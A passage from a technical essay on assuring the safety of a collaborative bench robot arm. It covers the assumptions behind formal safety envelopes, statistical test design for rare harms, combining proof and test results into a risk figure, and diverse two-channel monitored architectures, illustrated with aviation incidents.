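Rushby thinks that careful work could justify a probability of about one in 10,000 for errors in the formal statements, the same for gaps, and one in 100,000 for errors in the tool. These are degrees of belief, not measured rates. All three systems in the study by Fonseca and colleagues contained bugs, so one in 10,000 looks optimistic for software of that kind. But these systems were research prototypes of 20,000 to 54,000 lines, while Rushby has small, simple monitors in mind. The bench arm could come closer to his figures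 if its supervisor's code is short.

### An envelope that people switch off

In 1997, a Boeing 747 flew into the ground on Guam. According to *Hazards of Verification* (2009), the accident might not have happened if a safe-altitude warning system had been running. The system's operators had disabled it because it gave too many false alarms.

This case comes from aviation, but people who work with robots have an even stronger motive to bypass safeguards, because unnecessary stops also reduce output. If the bench arm stops needlessly for 10 seconds every minute, it loses a sixth of the shift. Somebody may then shrink the protective field or tape over a sensor. The proof would still be correct for the original system, but it would no longer apply to the arm as modified.

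Signs of tampering include a sudden drop in stops when the work hasn't changed, altered settings, and a badge left permanently in its reader. Unnecessary stops give people a reason to tamper, so an auditor should treat the number of them as safety data. A tamper-proof switch helps, but an envelope that causes fewer unnecessary stops also removes that reason.

### What would break SARA shield's assumptions

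Thumm and colleagues state their assumptions explicitly, which makes the shield easier to audit than most systems. The table lists what could violate each assumption at the bench.

| Assumption | What would break it |
|---|---|
| Sensors locate the person with limited error and delay | A box hides a hand, or an overloaded computer delivers its position late |
| No body part approaches faster than 1.6 m/s | The assembler grabs for a falling screw |
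| The arm follows its planned path within a known error | A brake wears, a part is too heavy, or somebody pushes the arm |
| Engineers know the joints' highest speed, acceleration and jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) | A software update raises a motor limit |
| The speed and acceleration of every point on the robot are known within limits | A technician fits a longer gripper without updating the model |
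| The person doesn't actively move into hurtful contact | A quick reach meets the arm head-on |
| A fixed map contains everything that could clamp a person | Somebody leaves a drawer open or parks a trolley beside the bench |

The experiments used a motion-tracking system to locate people. Thumm and colleagues say that laser scanners or depth cameras would also work, but each needs its own limits on error and delay.

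The assumption about active movement is probably the weakest at the bench. The shield accounts for a fast-moving hand when it calculates where contact could occur, but not when it calculates the force of that contact. If the arm moves at 0.5 metres per second and the assembler's free hand meets it head-on at 2.0 metres per second, the spring model gives a force of about 490 newtons, compared with 100 if the hand were still.

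The hand needs to move at only about 0.9 metres per second to exceed the 280-newton limit. An ordinary reach can be that fast, so this assumption may fail even when the assembler does nothing unusual. A layer of padding with a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre would halve the force to about 250 newtons, as long as it is thick enough to compress by a centimetre.

### Can a proof guarantee safety in the physical world?

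Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that others can check. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm, so the world model can include uncertainty.

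The bench arm's shield is a small example of this approach. Its world model consists of capsules, speed limits and braking times. Its specification is the table of energy limits, and its verifier checks every plan before the arm moves.

The main objection to formal safety guarantees is that nobody can model the physical world, especially people, well enough for the guarantees to mean much. The philosopher James Fetzer made the related argument in the 1980s that a proof applies to a program as a mathematical object but not to the physical machine that runs it. Rushby says the hazards he describes closely resemble Fetzer's concerns, but that most specialists were unmoved by Fetzer's argument because they already knew about the problems. Rushby recommends reducing the hazards to a level that matches the risk people accept for the system.

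At the bench, the objection is weaker than it sounds, because the shield only needs an upper limit on how far a hand could move before the arm stops. A crude model is enough as long as it includes every possible movement.

But including every movement can make the arm impractical. If engineers assumed a hand speed of 6 metres per second to cover even violent movements, the protective separation distance would be 2.85 metres. The arm would stop for almost anyone in the room, and staff would soon want to bypass the safety stop. Assuming 2.0 metres per second makes the arm more useful, but the assembler's hand will sometimes move faster than that.

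A quantitative guarantee could account for those occasions by including their probability. But someone has to count how often the assembler grabs for a falling screw, because no equation gives that frequency. The ten filmed shifts showed only that at most about 1.5 reaches per thousand exceed the limit, and a proof can't make that figure more precise.

The approach of Dalrymple and colleagues therefore works for the arm's geometry and mechanics over a fraction of a second. For human behaviour, the guarantee is only as reliable as the observations it is based on. The guarantee would be much harder to defend in a home, where the specification would have to cover objects such as lamp cords and glass pitchers. The bench arm also provides little evidence about AI systems whose effects spread over months.

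### The list of assumptions

The audit should list each assumption with one of three treatments. Engineers enforce an assumption by making it hard to violate. They monitor it if they can detect a violation early enough for the robot or the staff to respond. Otherwise, they measure how often it fails and add the result to the residual risk.

Hand speed belongs in the last group. A camera can record that a hand moved too fast, but often only when it is too late for the robot to brake.

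| Assumption for the bench arm | Treatment | Method |
|---|---|---|
| The map includes every surface that could clamp a hand | Enforce | Bolt down fixtures; put a barrier where trolleys could park |
| Tools and parts match the model | Enforce | Lock the tool changer; inspect parts on delivery |
| The gripper can't drop a part onto a hand | Enforce | Use a gripper that stays closed without power; block release above a hand |
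| The running program matches the formal model | Enforce | Lock the approved version; check recorded runs against the model before release |
| Hand positions arrive on time | Monitor | Stop the arm if a message is late |
| The brakes stop the arm within the assumed time | Monitor | Test daily; compare every stop with the model |
| Nobody has bypassed the envelope | Monitor | Report changed settings; review the number of stops each shift |
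| Hands approach no faster than 2.0 m/s | Measure | Film many more reaches |
| The camera doesn't miss a hand or misplace it beyond the error limit | Measure | Stage reaches with gloves, loose sleeves and partly hidden hands |
| A hand doesn't hit the arm hard enough to cause injury | Measure | Pad the arm, then count fast reaches across its path |

If none of these treatments fits an assumption, engineers should remove it from the proof and accept a slower robot. The test team can start with the last three rows, because the proof can't supply any of those rates.

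## Designing the statistical tests

The proof for the bench arm does not establish how often a hand moves faster than 2.0 metres per second, how often the camera misses a hand or gets its position wrong, or how often a hand hits the arm hard enough to cause injury. To measure these rates, the test team has to decide which events to count, what to divide the count by, and which reaches to sample.

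### What to count

The team can run tests with a dummy hand and count how often the arm breaches its limits. Counting injuries would be the most direct test, but nobody may injure people on purpose. Breaches should still be rare, with at most one in 100,000 hours if the arm is as safe as claimed.

Interventions by the safety envelope are far more frequent. If the bench arm brakes for a hand 30 times a shift, ten shifts give 300 events, which is enough to estimate the rate fairly precisely. But the rate is hard to interpret, because it falls both when the assembler keeps a safer distance and when the camera stops detecting hands.

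Assumption violations are usually the best events to count. For the harms the proof covers, nobody gets hurt unless an assumption fails, and violations are common enough to measure in a test of practical length. Thumm, Frei and colleagues did this with their camera system, counting a prediction failure whenever a body part left the region the system had predicted for it. They replayed each failure at random positions around a simulated robot to see how often it led to contact that the safety check had wrongly ruled out.

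The team should define a failure before the first trial, because the definition can greatly change the result. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested learned controllers in simulation and counted a run as unsafe if its accumulated safety cost exceeded a budget. For one controller under small disturbances, the average upper limit on the failure rate was 47.5% with a budget of 25 but 3.3% with a budget of 100, so anyone who chose the budget after seeing the data could have reported either figure.

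GS and colleagues also count an unfinished task as a failure, so that a controller can't look safe by ending every run early. This makes sense for somebody buying a controller, but for a safety claim the team should count task failures and safety failures separately, because a dropped part and a struck hand shouldn't be added together. One of the simulated controllers, for example, failed its task in only 1.5% of runs but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8%.

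### Per what, and from which reaches

A rate per hour is easy to compare with PFH_D, but it applies only to benches with the same exposure. A rate per encounter, such as per reach, avoids this problem, and the team can convert it to a rate per hour once they know how often people reach.

The hours in a per-hour rate can also include time when little happens. In *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), a robot practising with cubes spent about a quarter of its time returning to its start position and detecting objects. Rates per task are ambiguous when the robot can retry. *Physical AI* points out that a 90% success rate with retries is not equivalent to 90% on the first attempt. Each retry at the bench also gives the arm another chance to hit someone.

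The sampled reaches should match real use in their mix of people, gloves, lighting and tasks, because a controller's failure rate depends on the conditions it is tested in. One controller tested by GS and colleagues failed in 2.9% of runs with perfect sensors and in 39% after they added noise scaled to 5% of each measurement's range. The bench team can take the conditions to sample from the vetted ODD and their proportions from the filmed shifts.

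### A test without failures

Suppose every reach has the same probability p of a strike, and the reaches are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances in another. The probability of n reaches without a strike is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The probability that the limit is correct also depends on how plausible different rates were before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

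*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports that most research studies of robot policies rely on 20 to 40 real trials. If none of the trials fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true failure rate is 13.9% after 20 trials and 7.2% after 40. That many trials can show that a robot often completes its task, but they provide almost no evidence about rare injuries.

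If a robot fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). After T failure-free hours, the 95% upper confidence limit on λ is therefore about 3/T. Showing that the rate is at most one in a million per hour takes about 3 million failure-free hours. A fleet of 100 robots running nonstop would need about 3.4 years, and the software and operating conditions would have to stay the same throughout.

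Claims that fewer runs are enough deserve suspicion. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) cites an argument that 14 runs may demonstrate 90% reliability with 90% confidence. The basic formula requires 22. A product that fails one time in ten would pass 14 runs about 23% of the time, which is more than the 10% that 90% confidence allows. The lower figure must rely on another assumption, perhaps about how the product wears out.

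The same paper notes that developers may already have adjusted a system to pass the test. This is legitimate if the test uses fresh trials. But if they tuned the bench camera on the same gloves and lighting that the team then tests, a clean result mostly shows that the tuning worked for those conditions.

### A test with failures

If the arm does strike, the team can use the Clopper–Pearson bound. For k failures in n trials, it is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of only 5%:

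Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. With no failures, only the term (1 − p)ⁿ remains, so the formula reduces to the earlier one. Most statistics software solves the formula for p directly, as the 95% point of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

| Strikes | Upper limit after 1,000 reaches | Reaches needed to show at most 1 strike per 1,000 |
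|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 per 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 per 1,000 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3 per 1,000 | 6,300 |
| 10 | 16.9 per 1,000 | 17,000 |

GS and colleagues calculated similar figures for a limit of 5% at 90% confidence: 45 runs without a failure, 77 with one and 306 with ten. They suggest adding runs only while the preliminary results indicate that the controller could still pass.

Extending a test after a failure saves effort, but the confidence level no longer holds if the team simply recalculates the same bound after each extension. For example, a controller with a true failure rate just above 5% should fail the test, but it has about a 10% chance of completing 45 runs without a failure, which is the error the team accepted. If the team responds to one failure by extending the test to 77 runs, the chance of wrongly passing rises to about 14.5%. Another extension, to 105 runs with two failures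 allowed, raises it to almost 18%.

### Trials that resemble one another

Both bounds assume independent trials. GS and colleagues could meet this assumption by resetting their simulator to a fresh random state before each run. At a real bench, trials share people, gloves, lighting and a camera, so their results tend to be correlated.

Suppose the team stages 1,000 reaches, 100 with each of ten types of glove, and the camera never misses a hand. If the camera always detects a type of glove that it has detected once, the last 99 reaches with each type add no information. The team has in effect tested only ten gloves, and the camera could still miss up to 26% of glove types.

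Usually the truth lies between 10 and 1,000 independent trials. Survey statisticians estimate an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, from 0 for independent results to 1 for identical ones. With ρ at 0.1, the 1,000 reaches count as only about 92, and the upper limit rises from 0.3% to 3.2%. Putting n_eff into the zero-failure formula is a rule of thumb and doesn't give an exact bound, but it is much better than ignoring the correlation.

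Adding glove types helps more than adding reaches. With 100 types and ten reaches each, the same 1,000 reaches count as 526 independent ones, and the limit falls to 0.6%. The employer could also restrict the ODD to ten listed gloves. If the team then picks a glove from the list at random for each reach, with probability proportional to its use, the gloves no longer make the trials dependent, because no types are left untested.

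The team can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, and even a test with some failures may not give a precise estimate. *Practice Is Not Free* found no sign that retries after a failed attempt did worse than other attempts, but it had too few cases to rule out a moderate dependence. For the bench, the team should assume a pessimistic value of ρ unless it has earlier data from similar tests.

### Needing fewer real trials

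Automation can reduce the labor each real trial takes, but not the number of trials needed. *Physical AI* describes AutoEval, a system that resets the scene and scores the results itself. It ran about 850 drawer-task trials a day in one test cell, with three human interventions in 24 hours. At that pace, 3,000 clean reaches would take less than four days, but the 7.5 million needed to show at most one breach in 2.5 million reaches would take 24 years. Automatic scoring also makes mistakes. If it misses half of the strikes, the true upper limit on the strike rate is twice the calculated one.

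#### Stopping early

A sequential test lets the team check the results after every trial without losing the stated confidence. The classic version compares two hypotheses. For the bench arm, these could be a tolerable rate of one strike per 10,000 reaches and an intolerable rate of one per 1,000, with a 5% risk of error in each direction. Each clean reach shifts the evidence slightly toward the tolerable rate, and each strike shifts it strongly toward the intolerable one. The arm passes after about 3,270 clean reaches, or after about 5,830 reaches if it strikes once. It fails if it strikes twice within about the first 1,840 reaches.

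The fixed test needed 3,000 clean reaches, so the sequential test takes slightly longer when no strikes occur. However, it can continue after one strike, and it rejects a bad arm quickly. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (2020) uses this kind of test only to reject machines. In its numerical example, three machines behaved safely in 80% of trials, below the required 90%, and the test discarded all three.

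Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, report savings of up to 70%, but for a different question, namely which of two robot policies performs better on average. Their method starts with an evidence score of 1. After each pair of trials, it multiplies the score by

1 + ξ × (new policy's result − old policy's result)

Results range from 0 to 1, and ξ, also between 0 and 1, controls how strongly each pair of results affects the score. If the new policy is no better, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. So the team can stop and declare the new policy better as soon as the score reaches 20. With ξ at 0.5, if the new policy's result were always 0.8 and the old policy's always 0.4, the score would reach 20 after 17 pairs.

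The 70% saving comes from five simulated tasks, where the method needed 598 runs instead of 2,000. On real robots it needed 286 instead of 500, or 43% fewer. Much of the saving came from giving partial credit for partly finished tasks. When the researchers scored each run only as a success or failure, the best method needed 36% fewer runs in simulation and 25% fewer on real robots.

None of this lowers the number of trials needed to show that an injury is rare. Any test, sequential or not, that passes an arm after clearly fewer than 3/p clean trials would pass an arm with failure rate p by luck more than 5% of the time. If the team also records the smallest gap between hand and arm in each trial, it may see a problem before the first strike. But to estimate a strike rate from near misses, it would have to assume how quickly gaps become rarer as they get smaller.

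#### Correcting a simulation with real trials

A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight, but its results may be biased. Badithela and colleagues measure the bias by repeating some of the trials on a real robot:

estimate = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score)

The estimate of the robot's real-world score is its average score across all the simulated trials plus the average difference, real minus simulated, across the paired trials. If the robot averages 0.80 in simulation but scores 0.08 lower in the real trial of each pair than in the simulated one, the estimate is 0.72. The confidence interval has to allow for the uncertainty in both averages.

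They tested this with a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. A single real trial can turn out differently from the next even with the same starting position, so they averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions around each real one. With 60 pairs, the benefit depended on how well the simulated and real scores agreed:

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
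|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on a single task | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| The same policy, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

In the last row, leaving out just one starting position removed the benefit. The three remaining positions were all fairly easy, and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences between them.

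The method bounds an average task score, not the rate of a rare harm. The number of real trials still limits how tightly that rate can be bounded. If a simulated and a real arm agree in 60 paired reaches without a strike, the simulator could still miss strikes that occur in up to 4.9% of real reaches, and running a million more simulated reaches would not lower that figure.

#### Making rare events common

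Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more frequent in simulation and then corrects for it. Suppose one reach in 1,000 is faster than 2.0 metres per second. The team simulates 1,000 reaches but makes half of them fast. Each fast reach gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, the real frequency of fast reaches divided by their frequency in the test. If the arm strikes in 50 of the fast reaches and none of the others, the estimated strike rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or one in 10,000. In ordinary simulation, the team would need about 500,000 reaches to see 50 strikes.

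However, this method requires the team to know how often events such as fast reaches really occur. If fast reaches are three times as common as assumed, strikes will also be three times as common as estimated. Badithela and colleagues mention that researchers have used the method for self-driving cars, but warn that a poor model of the real environment can bias the resulting guarantee.

The test also has to include every kind of failure often enough. At the bench, each slow reach has a weight of about 2, so a single strike during a slow reach would add 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, 20 times the total from all 50 strikes during fast reaches. Because one strike could change the estimate this much, the team would have to simulate many more slow reaches before trusting it.

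#### Searching for failures

Adaptive search uses earlier results to decide what to test next. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) first simulated 10,000 pick-and-place attempts with one robot arm, spread evenly over ranges of friction, weight, object size and other conditions. It then simulated 10,000 more in the region where the arm had succeeded 30 to 70% of the time. This showed more precisely where success turns into failure, for instance with heavy, slippery objects. These 20,000 attempts and another 10,000 with a second arm took less than 14 hours in total on one graphics card.

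The arm succeeded in 33.3% of the evenly spread attempts, 63.9% of the focused ones and 48.6% overall. To estimate its success rate in a factory, where friction and weight aren't spread evenly over wide ranges, the team would have to reweight these results by how often each condition occurs there, as in importance sampling.

The 30 to 70% region is also the wrong place to search in safety tests, because an arm near people should almost never fail. The team needs to look for rare failures in conditions where the arm normally succeeds. Kim works for the company behind the tool, and the tests involved no real robot. Still, a search like this can find faults that a random sample would miss, and the team can fix them before the counted trials begin.

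### Where testing fails

The team can't stage a situation that nobody has thought of. In *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues (2026) reviewed 247 papers on robot testing and concluded that failures are hard to anticipate because robots operate in so many different situations. The best response is to sample situations from real work instead of relying on a list of them, and to estimate how much the sample still misses.

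A simple method for this, the Good–Turing estimate, divides the number of kinds of event seen exactly once by the total number of events. Suppose the team sorts the 2,000 filmed reaches into kinds, such as reaching for a screw or wiping the bench, and six kinds occur only once. About 0.3% of future reaches, or three every five shifts, will be of a kind not among those filmed. The safety envelope still covers them as long as its assumptions hold.

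People also change their behaviour as they get used to a robot. After a few months without an incident, the assembler may begin reaching under the moving arm to save a second. Someone else may be nervous at first and jerk a hand away. A test in the first week would misjudge how both of them behave later, however many trials it included.

The team can respond by filming over several months, running the arm slowly at first, and comparing the results week by week. If the number of close reaches per shift rises from 20 to 60, the early data no longer represent how people work at the bench, so the team shouldn't combine them with the later data.

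Simulator error is easier to detect, at least in principle. Chur and colleagues list friction, deforming materials and sensor noise among the things simulators get wrong. Kim reports that one learned model succeeded in 97.65% of trials on a benchmark in one simulator and in none of 68 industrial scenarios in another. He attributes the failure to the change of simulator, but the scenarios changed as well. All seven learned models scored zero in the second simulator, so there could also be a problem in how he connected them.

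Simulators can still be useful. *Physical AI* describes one whose success rates for six versions of a robot policy had a correlation of 0.92 with real success rates. But that agreement covers only the policies and tasks in the comparison. The survey warns that an updated policy can lead the robot into situations where nobody has checked the simulator, even if the simulator hasn't changed. The bench team should therefore repeat some paired real trials with each new policy and confirm any important simulated failure on the real arm.

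Test results apply only to the software version tested, because even a change that seems purely technical can affect a robot's performance. *Physical AI* cites an experiment in which storing a robot policy's numbers with 8 bits instead of 16 lowered its success rate from 71.3% to 58.1%. The researchers attributed this to slower computation, which changed how the robot interacted with its surroundings. With only 80 runs per version, the difference could also be due to chance.

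The safe response is to lock the version before the test and restart the count after any change, unless there is a good argument for reusing old results. The envelope makes such arguments easier. If an update affects only the task controller, the proof still holds, and so do the measurements of the camera, as long as the controller doesn't share the camera's computer or change what the camera sees.

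### A test plan for the bench arm

The team needs all three upper limits to hold together. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 15%. GS and colleagues had the same problem with nine noise settings and divided the permitted error among them. For the bench, each limit gets a third of the 5%, which raises the upper limit after n tests without a failure from 3/n to about 4.1/n.

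The figures below are invented. Six assemblers take turns at the bench for 150 shifts, while the arm runs slowly and its padding measures the force of any contact. The team tests the camera with 20,000 reaches by a mechanical dummy hand. Before each reach, the team randomly picks a glove from the list, a sleeve, a light level and the position of a box.

| Event | Trials | Events | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
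| A hand moves faster than 2.0 m/s | 30,000 filmed reaches | 3 | 3.1 per 10,000 |
| The camera misses a hand or misplaces it beyond the error limit | 20,000 reaches by the dummy hand | 0 | 2.0 per 10,000 |
| A hand hits the padded arm above the force limit | 30,000 filmed reaches | 0 | 1.4 per 10,000 |

The limits for the filmed reaches are calculated as if the reaches were independent. If all three fast reaches came from one assembler, the team should calculate a separate limit for that person or film more people.

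If the camera had missed one hand, the team could have either reported a limit of 3.0 per 10,000 or fixed the fault and repeated all 20,000 reaches, which takes about 56 hours at six a minute. The team could not have reused the 19,999 good results after a fix, because they came from the old version.

These upper limits are 340 to 780 times the claimed maximum of one breach in 2.5 million reaches. The real breach rate should be far lower, but these three counts don't show by how much.

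## Combining proof and test results into one risk figure

The safety claim requires that the bench arm breach its limits at most once per 100,000 hours. To check this, engineers have to combine the proof with the test results. They list the ways harm can occur despite the proof and work out how often each one happens.

### No failures inside, few outside

He and colleagues, whose roadmap divides scenarios into a proved part and a tested part, state the division as two conditions:

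f(s) = 0 for every scenario s in Ω

E[f(s)] < θ, counting only failures outside Ω

The set Ω contains the scenarios that a formal proof covers. The function f(s) is 1 if the robot fails in scenario s and 0 if it doesn't, and θ is the highest acceptable failure rate. E is the average over all use, with each scenario weighted by how often it occurs.

The division saves a lot of testing if the proof covers most of what happens. Suppose the proof covers 99.9% of reaches, and the robot is allowed at most one failure per million reaches. It can then fail in up to one in a thousand of the remaining reaches, and 3,000 trials without a failure can show that it meets this limit with 95% confidence. Sampling from all reaches would take 3 million trials. But the team has to know that the remaining reaches make up only 0.1% of the total and be able to stage them in tests.

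The failure rate measured outside Ω can be wrong for three reasons, so He and colleagues add an allowance for each:

measured rate + error in the scenario mix + sampling error + gap between test and reality < θ

Test results can misstate the real risk if the tests don't include each scenario as often as it occurs in use. Suppose the bench camera misses one gloved hand in 1,000 and never misses a bare one. If the team uses gloves in 20% of its trials but the assembler wears them for 60% of reaches, the test result is 2 misses per 10,000 reaches and the real rate is 6. He et al. propose searching for the scenario whose assumed frequency is furthest from the real one. They admit that this is usually a dangerous scenario with very little data.

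Sampling error arises because a limited number of trials can, by chance, show a lower rate of harm than the true one. He et al. estimate this error with a normal distribution, which is a poor choice when harm is rare. If a test has no failures, the estimated spread of its results is zero, and so is the calculated error. The exact zero-failure bound avoids this problem.

Running more trials does not close the gap between test and reality. For example, if a dummy hand is easier to see than a real one, the camera may miss real hands twice as often. He et al. suggest correcting test results with weights, especially for scenarios in which a small disturbance decides the outcome. Weighting can correct a simulator that exaggerates failures, but not one that misses them, because a failure count of zero stays zero under any weight.

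They also present a theorem that the division reduces the overall error, but in their proof the error in the scenario mix and the sampling error stay the same size. The main practical advantage is that the team has fewer scenarios to model and stage.

### The sum for the bench arm

At the bench, Ω contains all the time during which the conditions of the operational design domain (ODD) hold, the proof's assumptions are true and the envelope works as intended. Harm can occur if an assumption fails inside the ODD, if the arm leaves its ODD and nothing detects this, or if the envelope has a defect. Here, harm means any breach of the speed or force limits in the claim. Its hourly rate R is at most

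R = λ_v × h_v + λ_u × h_u + p_d × λ_c

λ_v is the hourly rate of assumption violations, and h_v is the share of them that lead to harm. λ_u and h_u are the same quantities for undetected exits from the ODD. p_d is the probability that the envelope is defective, and λ_c is the hourly rate at which the task controller would cause harm without an envelope.

The following values are invented to illustrate the calculation.

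| How harm gets past the proof | Frequency or probability | Harm that follows | Harms per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assumption fails inside the ODD | 0.001 per hour | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| The arm leaves its ODD undetected | 0.0001 per hour | 1 in 100 | 1.0 |
| The envelope is defective | 0.001 | 0.0001 per hour | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 1.2 |

Undetected exits cause more than four fifths of the total risk, although they happen only a tenth as often as assumption violations. Most fast reaches do no harm, but a visitor the scanner misses may lean across the bench while the arm is moving at full speed.

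Engineers can use the sum to decide what to improve. A second scanner that halves the undetected exits would lower the total to 0.7 per million hours. Making a defect in the envelope ten times less likely would lower it only to 1.11.

The total is about an eighth of the ten breaches per million hours that the claim allows. Random hardware failures in a single level d safety function can take up another tenth of that allowance.

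However, the table's value for assumption violations is optimistic. The invented test results had upper limits of 3.1 fast reaches and 2.0 camera errors per 10,000 reaches. At 25 reaches an hour, these limits together allow up to 0.013 violations per hour, 13 times the value in the table. Using that figure raises the total to 2.4 per million hours, still well within the claim. The total does not include hard hits by a moving hand because the claim excludes them.

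### Testing each factor

Showing directly that a robot causes at most one harm per million hours takes about 3 million hours of testing without harm. The team can test the factors that multiply to give this rate much faster, because each is much larger than their product.

| Factor | Test | Clean trials for 95% confidence in this factor alone | Clean trials for 95% confidence in all five |
|---|---|---|---|
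| 0.001 violations per hour | Film normal work | 3,000 hours | 4,600 hours |
| Harm in 1 of 10,000 violations | Stage fast and hidden reaches with a dummy hand | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 0.0001 undetected exits per hour | Send a dummy visitor into the protected area | 60,000 | 92,000 |
| Harm in 1 of 100 undetected exits | Repeat this with the scanner off | 300 | 460 |
| 0.0001 harms per hour by the task controller | Stage ordinary reaches with the envelope off | 750,000 | 1.15 million |
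| Defective envelope with probability 0.001 | No practical trial | – | – |

Testing for undetected exits by observing the bench would take 30,000 hours, but ordinary exits are common, at about 1.6 an hour in the filmed shifts, nearly all by visitors. If the team assumes two an hour to be safe, the monitoring can be allowed to miss at most one exit in 20,000. The team can check this with 60,000 staged exits.

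The last column is higher because all five limits have to hold at the same time, so each may have only a 1% chance of being wrong. This raises the number of clean trials needed from about 3/p to 4.6/p. At six trials a minute, the staged trials take about 3,600 hours. With the filming, the programme takes about 8,200 hours, less than 0.3% of the time needed for the direct test.

Most of the staged trials test the task controller, which contributes little to the total risk. The team could accept a limit of 0.001 harms per hour for the controller, which would require only 115,000 reaches. The total risk would rise from 1.2 to 2.1 harms per million hours, still well within the claimed limit.

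Multiplying the factors is correct only if the staged violations resemble the real ones. An assembler who lunges for a falling part may reach straight toward the gripper, while a dummy hand that moves in random directions usually misses it. If real violations cause harm three times as often as staged ones, their contribution to the risk is three times the calculated value.

### A tested channel beside one that may be perfect

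The last product in the sum, p_d × λ_c, treats a defect in the envelope as independent of mistakes by the task controller. Engineers can't normally assume this about two pieces of software, because both tend to fail in the same difficult situations. Suppose 1% of demands (situations in which the system has to act) are difficult, and two programs each fail in a tenth of these and nowhere else. Each program then fails once per 1,000 demands, and both may fail together once per 10,000. Multiplying their failure rates would give once per million.

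Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a case in which multiplication is allowed, described in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. One of them had helped assess the protection system of the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary channel is hard-wired and so simple that it might contain no design faults.

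Littlewood and Rushby call such a simple channel "possibly perfect". Perfect means that it will never fail critically, however long it runs. If p_A is the probability that the complex channel A fails on a demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is not perfect, then

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The probability of system failure is then the probability that A fails on the demand and B is imperfect. B's imperfection is permanent and doesn't vary between easy and difficult demands. Knowing that B is imperfect therefore doesn't change the chance that A fails on a particular demand, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

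This independence holds if p_A and p_B are known. Real assessors have to estimate both, and their estimates may be linked. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, B's developers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a probability C of faults that affect both channels:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

P_A and P_B are now the assessors' estimates. If C is one in 100,000, P_A is one in 1,000 and P_B is one in 100, the system fails in at most about two demands per 100,000. Improving both channels to one in 10,000 would reduce their product to one in 100 million, but the total would stay at about one in 100,000 because of C. British assessors often refuse to accept a failure probability below about one in 10,000 or 100,000 for any system, and Littlewood and Rushby interpret this limit as an allowance for such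 shared faults.

The bench arm resembles a variant that Littlewood and Rushby call a monitored architecture. The complex channel performs the task, and the simple one monitors for danger and triggers a safe response. The rate of undetected danger is at most the complex channel's failure rate times the probability that the monitor is imperfect, plus the failure rate of anything the two channels share. With the task controller as the complex channel and the envelope as the monitor, this bound is p_d × λ_c plus a term for a shared camera or computer. Littlewood and Rushby consider one in 1,000 a modest and plausible probability of imperfection for a simple monitor.

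However, they don't extend the idea of perfection to the property that the monitor checks. "The hand is outside the protective distance" is a statement about the world, and sensors establish it more reliably in some situations than in others, so assessors should measure how often it is wrong. The bench sum therefore needs separate terms for assumption violations and undetected exits.

### Needless interventions

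A monitor can also cause harm by intervening when nothing is wrong. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their instrument displays went blank. The monitoring software treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset, but the aircraft was rolling that fast. Littlewood and Rushby note that the monitor met its requirements, so proving its code correct wouldn't have helped.

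They include such events in the overall risk:

risk = c₁ × rate of missed dangers + c₂ × rate of needless interventions

c₁ and c₂ are the costs of each event. If a needless intervention would be very costly, they want the probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect to be as low as one in a million. They would accept about one in 1,000 if tests show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise a false alarm.

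The bench arm's cautious envelope also causes many needless stops. Suppose the arm brakes 30 times a shift, or almost four times an hour. If one stop in a million trapped a hand, the stops alone would add almost four harms per million hours, three times the total from the sum. The stop tests at every surface therefore need as much care as the scanner tests.

### Causes that defeat both kinds of evidence

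On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the fuel system was calculating correct pump commands but couldn't send them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

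Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers made the warning system ignore the alarm to prevent false alarms. This made the monitor depend on the equipment it was meant to check. A robot supplier could make the same mistake after complaints about needless stops, for instance by letting the envelope ignore the scanner whenever the task controller's camera detects nobody. A single camera fault could then disable both the controller's protection and the envelope's.

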